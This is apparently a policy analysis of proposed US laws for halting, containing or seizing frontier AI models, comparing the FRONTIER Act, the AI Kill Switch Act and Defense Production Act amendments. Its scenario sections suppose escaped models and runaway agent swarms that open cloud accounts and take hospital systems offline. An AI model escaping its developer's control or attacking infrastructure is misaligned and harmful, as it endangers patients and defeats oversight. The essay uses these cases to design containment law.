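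The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if it seemed likely to arise. The bill requires only proposals, so the government would still need another law to take over a company. But developers would have to give the department their weights, code and training data on request, and could not deploy an advanced model without complying. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

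Other proposals would restrict AI more. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.

It is unclear whether any of these bills will pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined AI package that could get a floor vote in December. By late November his co-author, Lori Trahan, had published an outline of a revised version but no bill text. She may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced,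 and Trump could veto what the new Democratic majorities pass.

### The drafting choices

The table gives the best model for each element, drawn from existing law where possible, and the main change it would need.

| Element | Best model | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | FRONTIER Act's computing threshold | Let officials lower it; add anyone holding a covered model's weights |
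| Trigger | Danger to public safety, as in 42 U.S.C. 2236 | List the facts that count as danger |
| Graded orders before possession | AI Kill Switch Act's steps, then Section 18's default rule | Allow possession if a willing company cannot comply |
| Halting training or deployment | FRONTIER Act's emergency orders | Add faster court review |
| Custody of weights | Recapture of nuclear material | Account for every known copy; forbid other government use |
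| Cloud providers | Title I allocations and liability shield | Allow an order that leaves chips idle |
| Keeping staff | None; the 1943 wage freeze is a warning | Let the agency raise pay at once |
| Reporting to Congress | FRONTIER Act's three-day notice | End possession unless Congress approves it |

A computing threshold avoids arguments over whether a data center is a "plant". Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could issue orders to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the company's revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so it would miss a start-up or a developer that kept its best model to itself. But the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold and not lower it, so it might not cover a company that used better methods to train an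 equally dangerous model with half the computing. It might also not cover a thief who has a model's weights but hasn't trained a model.

The trigger is harder to write. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, notes that three of the four events that developers must report under the FRONTIER Act require no harm, whereas an emergency order requires a risk of very large harm. Officials might therefore learn that a model has escaped but have to wait to act until they could predict a catastrophe. Congress could instead allow a short order when a developer has lost control of a running model and can't promptly regain it, when someone has stolen the weights, or when nobody competent is guarding them. Requiring that the developer can't promptly regain control would exclude minor failures, such as an agent ignoring one instruction while editing a spreadsheet. To extend the order, officials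 would have to show a catastrophic risk.

Graded orders could start by slowing a model or disabling one capability, and move to a full shutdown only if that failed. Fines would do little to enforce these orders. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, while the maximum civil penalty for defying an order is $10 million a day per violation under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's court injunctions and prison terms of up to ten years would probably deter executives more.

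The FRONTIER Act is also better suited to halting training because it covers "development", while the actions listed in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly concern running models and user access. An order under the FRONTIER Act normally extends to models made by modifying the suspended one or trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered copy.

No pending bill deals adequately with custody of model weights. The FRONTIER Act includes "storage" in its definition of catastrophic risk but not in its power to issue orders, so a developer could obey an order to halt completely and still leave the weights on a badly guarded server. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the developer to preserve the weights. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create another copy at the Energy Department, which would help with testing but add another place from which the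 weights could be stolen.

A custody order could make the developer list every known copy of the model's weights, delete most of them, and encrypt the rest with two keys, one held by the company and one by the Energy Department, so that neither could run the model alone. The statute should also bar the government from using the weights for anything except containment and safety testing. Otherwise the Pentagon could use a safety order to get what it had failed to obtain by contract.

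Orders must also reach the companies that own the chips. The FRONTIER Act binds anyone who knows of an order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer, so Commerce could serve a copy on Amazon and require it to stop supporting a suspended run. Commerce's authority would be less certain if runaway agents had opened accounts at a cloud company that had no dealings with the developer. A simpler rule would let officials send orders directly to any data center running the model. An expired 2024 U.S. Senate bill had a section on overseeing frontier models, certain chips and cloud infrastructure together, which suggests that a single statute could cover all three.

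To retain staff, Congress can offer them money and limit the work they are assigned. If the government needed 300 of Anthropic's employees and paid each $1 million to stay for ninety days, the cost would be $300 million, about 5 percent of one month's compute bills. To keep employees with moral objections, the statute could bar the agency from assigning them to unrelated military projects.

The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to send Congress each order within three days. That suits an emergency better than Section 18's sixty days of advance notice, but Commerce could renew its orders indefinitely without a vote in Congress. Possession should be harder to prolong. It could end after 14 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it, which would resemble the short seizure whose legality Justice Frankfurter left undecided in the steel case. Automatic expiry would also avoid the constitutional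 problem with legislative vetoes.

The statute would have to set compensation for property the government takes or uses. It would have to give the company a prompt hearing at which the government must justify its order. The statute and each order issued under it would need an end date.

### Two designs on the first day

Congress could amend the old laws or write a separate one. An amendment to Section 18 could add "AI models, model weights and computing services" to "articles or materials", and an amendment to Title I could name them in its definitions. A separate statute would combine the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders with the changes in the table.

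The Cato Institute reports that an employee of one AI developer speculated at a recent conference that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. Suppose this happens. The agents run an unreleased model on chips that the developer rents from two cloud companies, and the developer has lost control of some of the agents.

| Task on Monday | Amended Section 18 and Title I | Separate statute |
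|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Try to reassign their chips to defense work | Order the developer and both cloud companies to shut them down |
| Help the hospitals | Place priority orders for security services and computing | Nothing, unless Congress adds a purchasing power |
| Secure the weights | Order a copy, with a deadline to deliver | Seal the known copies |
| Take possession | Not until the developer defaults | Yes, where the developer cannot comply |
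| Inform Congress | 60 days before any Section 18 order above $25 million | Within three days after the order |

Amending the old laws would make it much easier for the Pentagon to buy a model from an unwilling developer. On Monday, though, officials would want to stop a model, and the amended laws would have them order more of it. Their most useful step would be a priority order requiring security firms to help the hospitals, which Title I of the Defense Production Act may already allow.

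Under the separate statute, the Secretary could sign a provisional order that morning and serve it on all three companies. But how well the order worked would depend on the government's information. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that independent reviewers of the largest developers would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours, which is too slow for a hospital attack. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for giving many duties, including advice on emergency orders, to an office it hardly sets up. Without its own experts, Commerce would have to rely on the developer to say where the agents were running.

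A separate statute is the better design for stopping a model. Congress could still make a small amendment to Title I of the Defense Production Act to settle whether weights and hosted access count as materials and services. That amendment could go into the bill that renews the Act, but it would lapse whenever Title I did.

### Public control, private control and the positions between

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the public to take AI companies from their owners without compensation. He argues that a few executives control a weapon of mass destruction, and that outsiders can't tell whether the industry's warnings of extinction are honest or meant to raise share prices. He suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

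That Act doesn't let the government take a company, and American owners have a constitutional right to payment. His point about secrecy is stronger, but it supports inspections at least as well as ownership. Inspections would also be far cheaper and would not drive out the staff.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects government ownership in any form. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He would prefer broad taxes or general regulation. This is a good argument against running a developer for years, but it has less force against stopping one model for 45 days, because rival companies could keep experimenting.

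But Thierer also opposes a standby shutdown power. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were very unlikely to be able to use one immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that it was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable if the government doesn't know where a model is running, but weaker if the developer or its cloud company can identify the machines and refuses to switch them off.

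Licensing is one middle position. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to it by making participation in federal testing a condition of deployment. Under licensing, officials would know before an emergency who holds the most capable models, as they do with radio transmitters and plutonium. Licensing would also delay every developer, including those whose models turn out to be harmless.

Public equity is another option. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a Sanders bill that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" AI company and pay the public an annual dividend. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) criticizes the federal stakes already acquired in 40 companies as bids for control with no exit strategy. Equity would give the public a share of the profits but do little in an emergency. Half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would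 not outvote the founders on most matters. The government would also have a financial reason not to stop a profitable model.

The Cato Institute recommends writing narrow emergency rules in advance. Its advice concerns state governors, but most of it would suit a federal statute: independent evidence that an emergency exists, legislative approval within a period such as 14 days, and new evidence for each renewal. Cato would also exclude the power to commandeer property. That limit is sensible when a company can carry out an order itself, but it would leave officials without a remedy if the developer had collapsed or lost control of its servers.

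Some business leaders also support emergency powers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### Would officials use the power as a threat?

Officials would probably use a power to halt AI models as a threat. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic and the reported discussions about Nvidia both involved the Defense Production Act, and an order halting a company's main product would frighten it more than a priority order. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose more than $8 billion in sales if all its models were halted for 45 days. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the threat by barring most court challenges to a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic won a preliminary ruling within a month of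 the measures it challenged.

Supporters of a new statute can reply that officials made those threats without one. Presidents have also stretched old laws for more than a century, from the Smith and Wesson seizure to the tariffs of 2025. Leaving the law unchanged would therefore not protect developers from threats, and officials in a real emergency would have to improvise with powers that courts might reject.

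That reply works only if the new statute replaces the old powers. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer reassign a developer's chips under Title I for that reason, and the developer could sue if Commerce tried. Even an export ban might be unenforceable if officials imposed it on those grounds.

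The clause has a large gap, though, because it depends on the government's reason for acting. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, so the clause would not have stopped its threat. An official who wanted to punish a developer could avoid the clause by citing military supply instead of catastrophic risk. Congress could narrow the gap by forbidding officials from using priority orders or allocations to change a company's management, its political positions or its terms for unrelated customers.

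An exclusivity clause could also do harm if the trigger were too narrow. An escaped model that threatened $500 million in damage but no lives would fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and officials would be left to argue over whether the clause still allowed them to use older laws. A broader trigger for short orders would reduce that risk but give officials more occasions to make threats.

Faster court review would help with both problems. A judge could examine a provisional order within a week, while it stayed in force, and cancel it if officials could not produce evidence of the listed facts. Congress could also require agencies to report every warning that they might use the statute, including warnings that led a company to give in before anyone signed an order.
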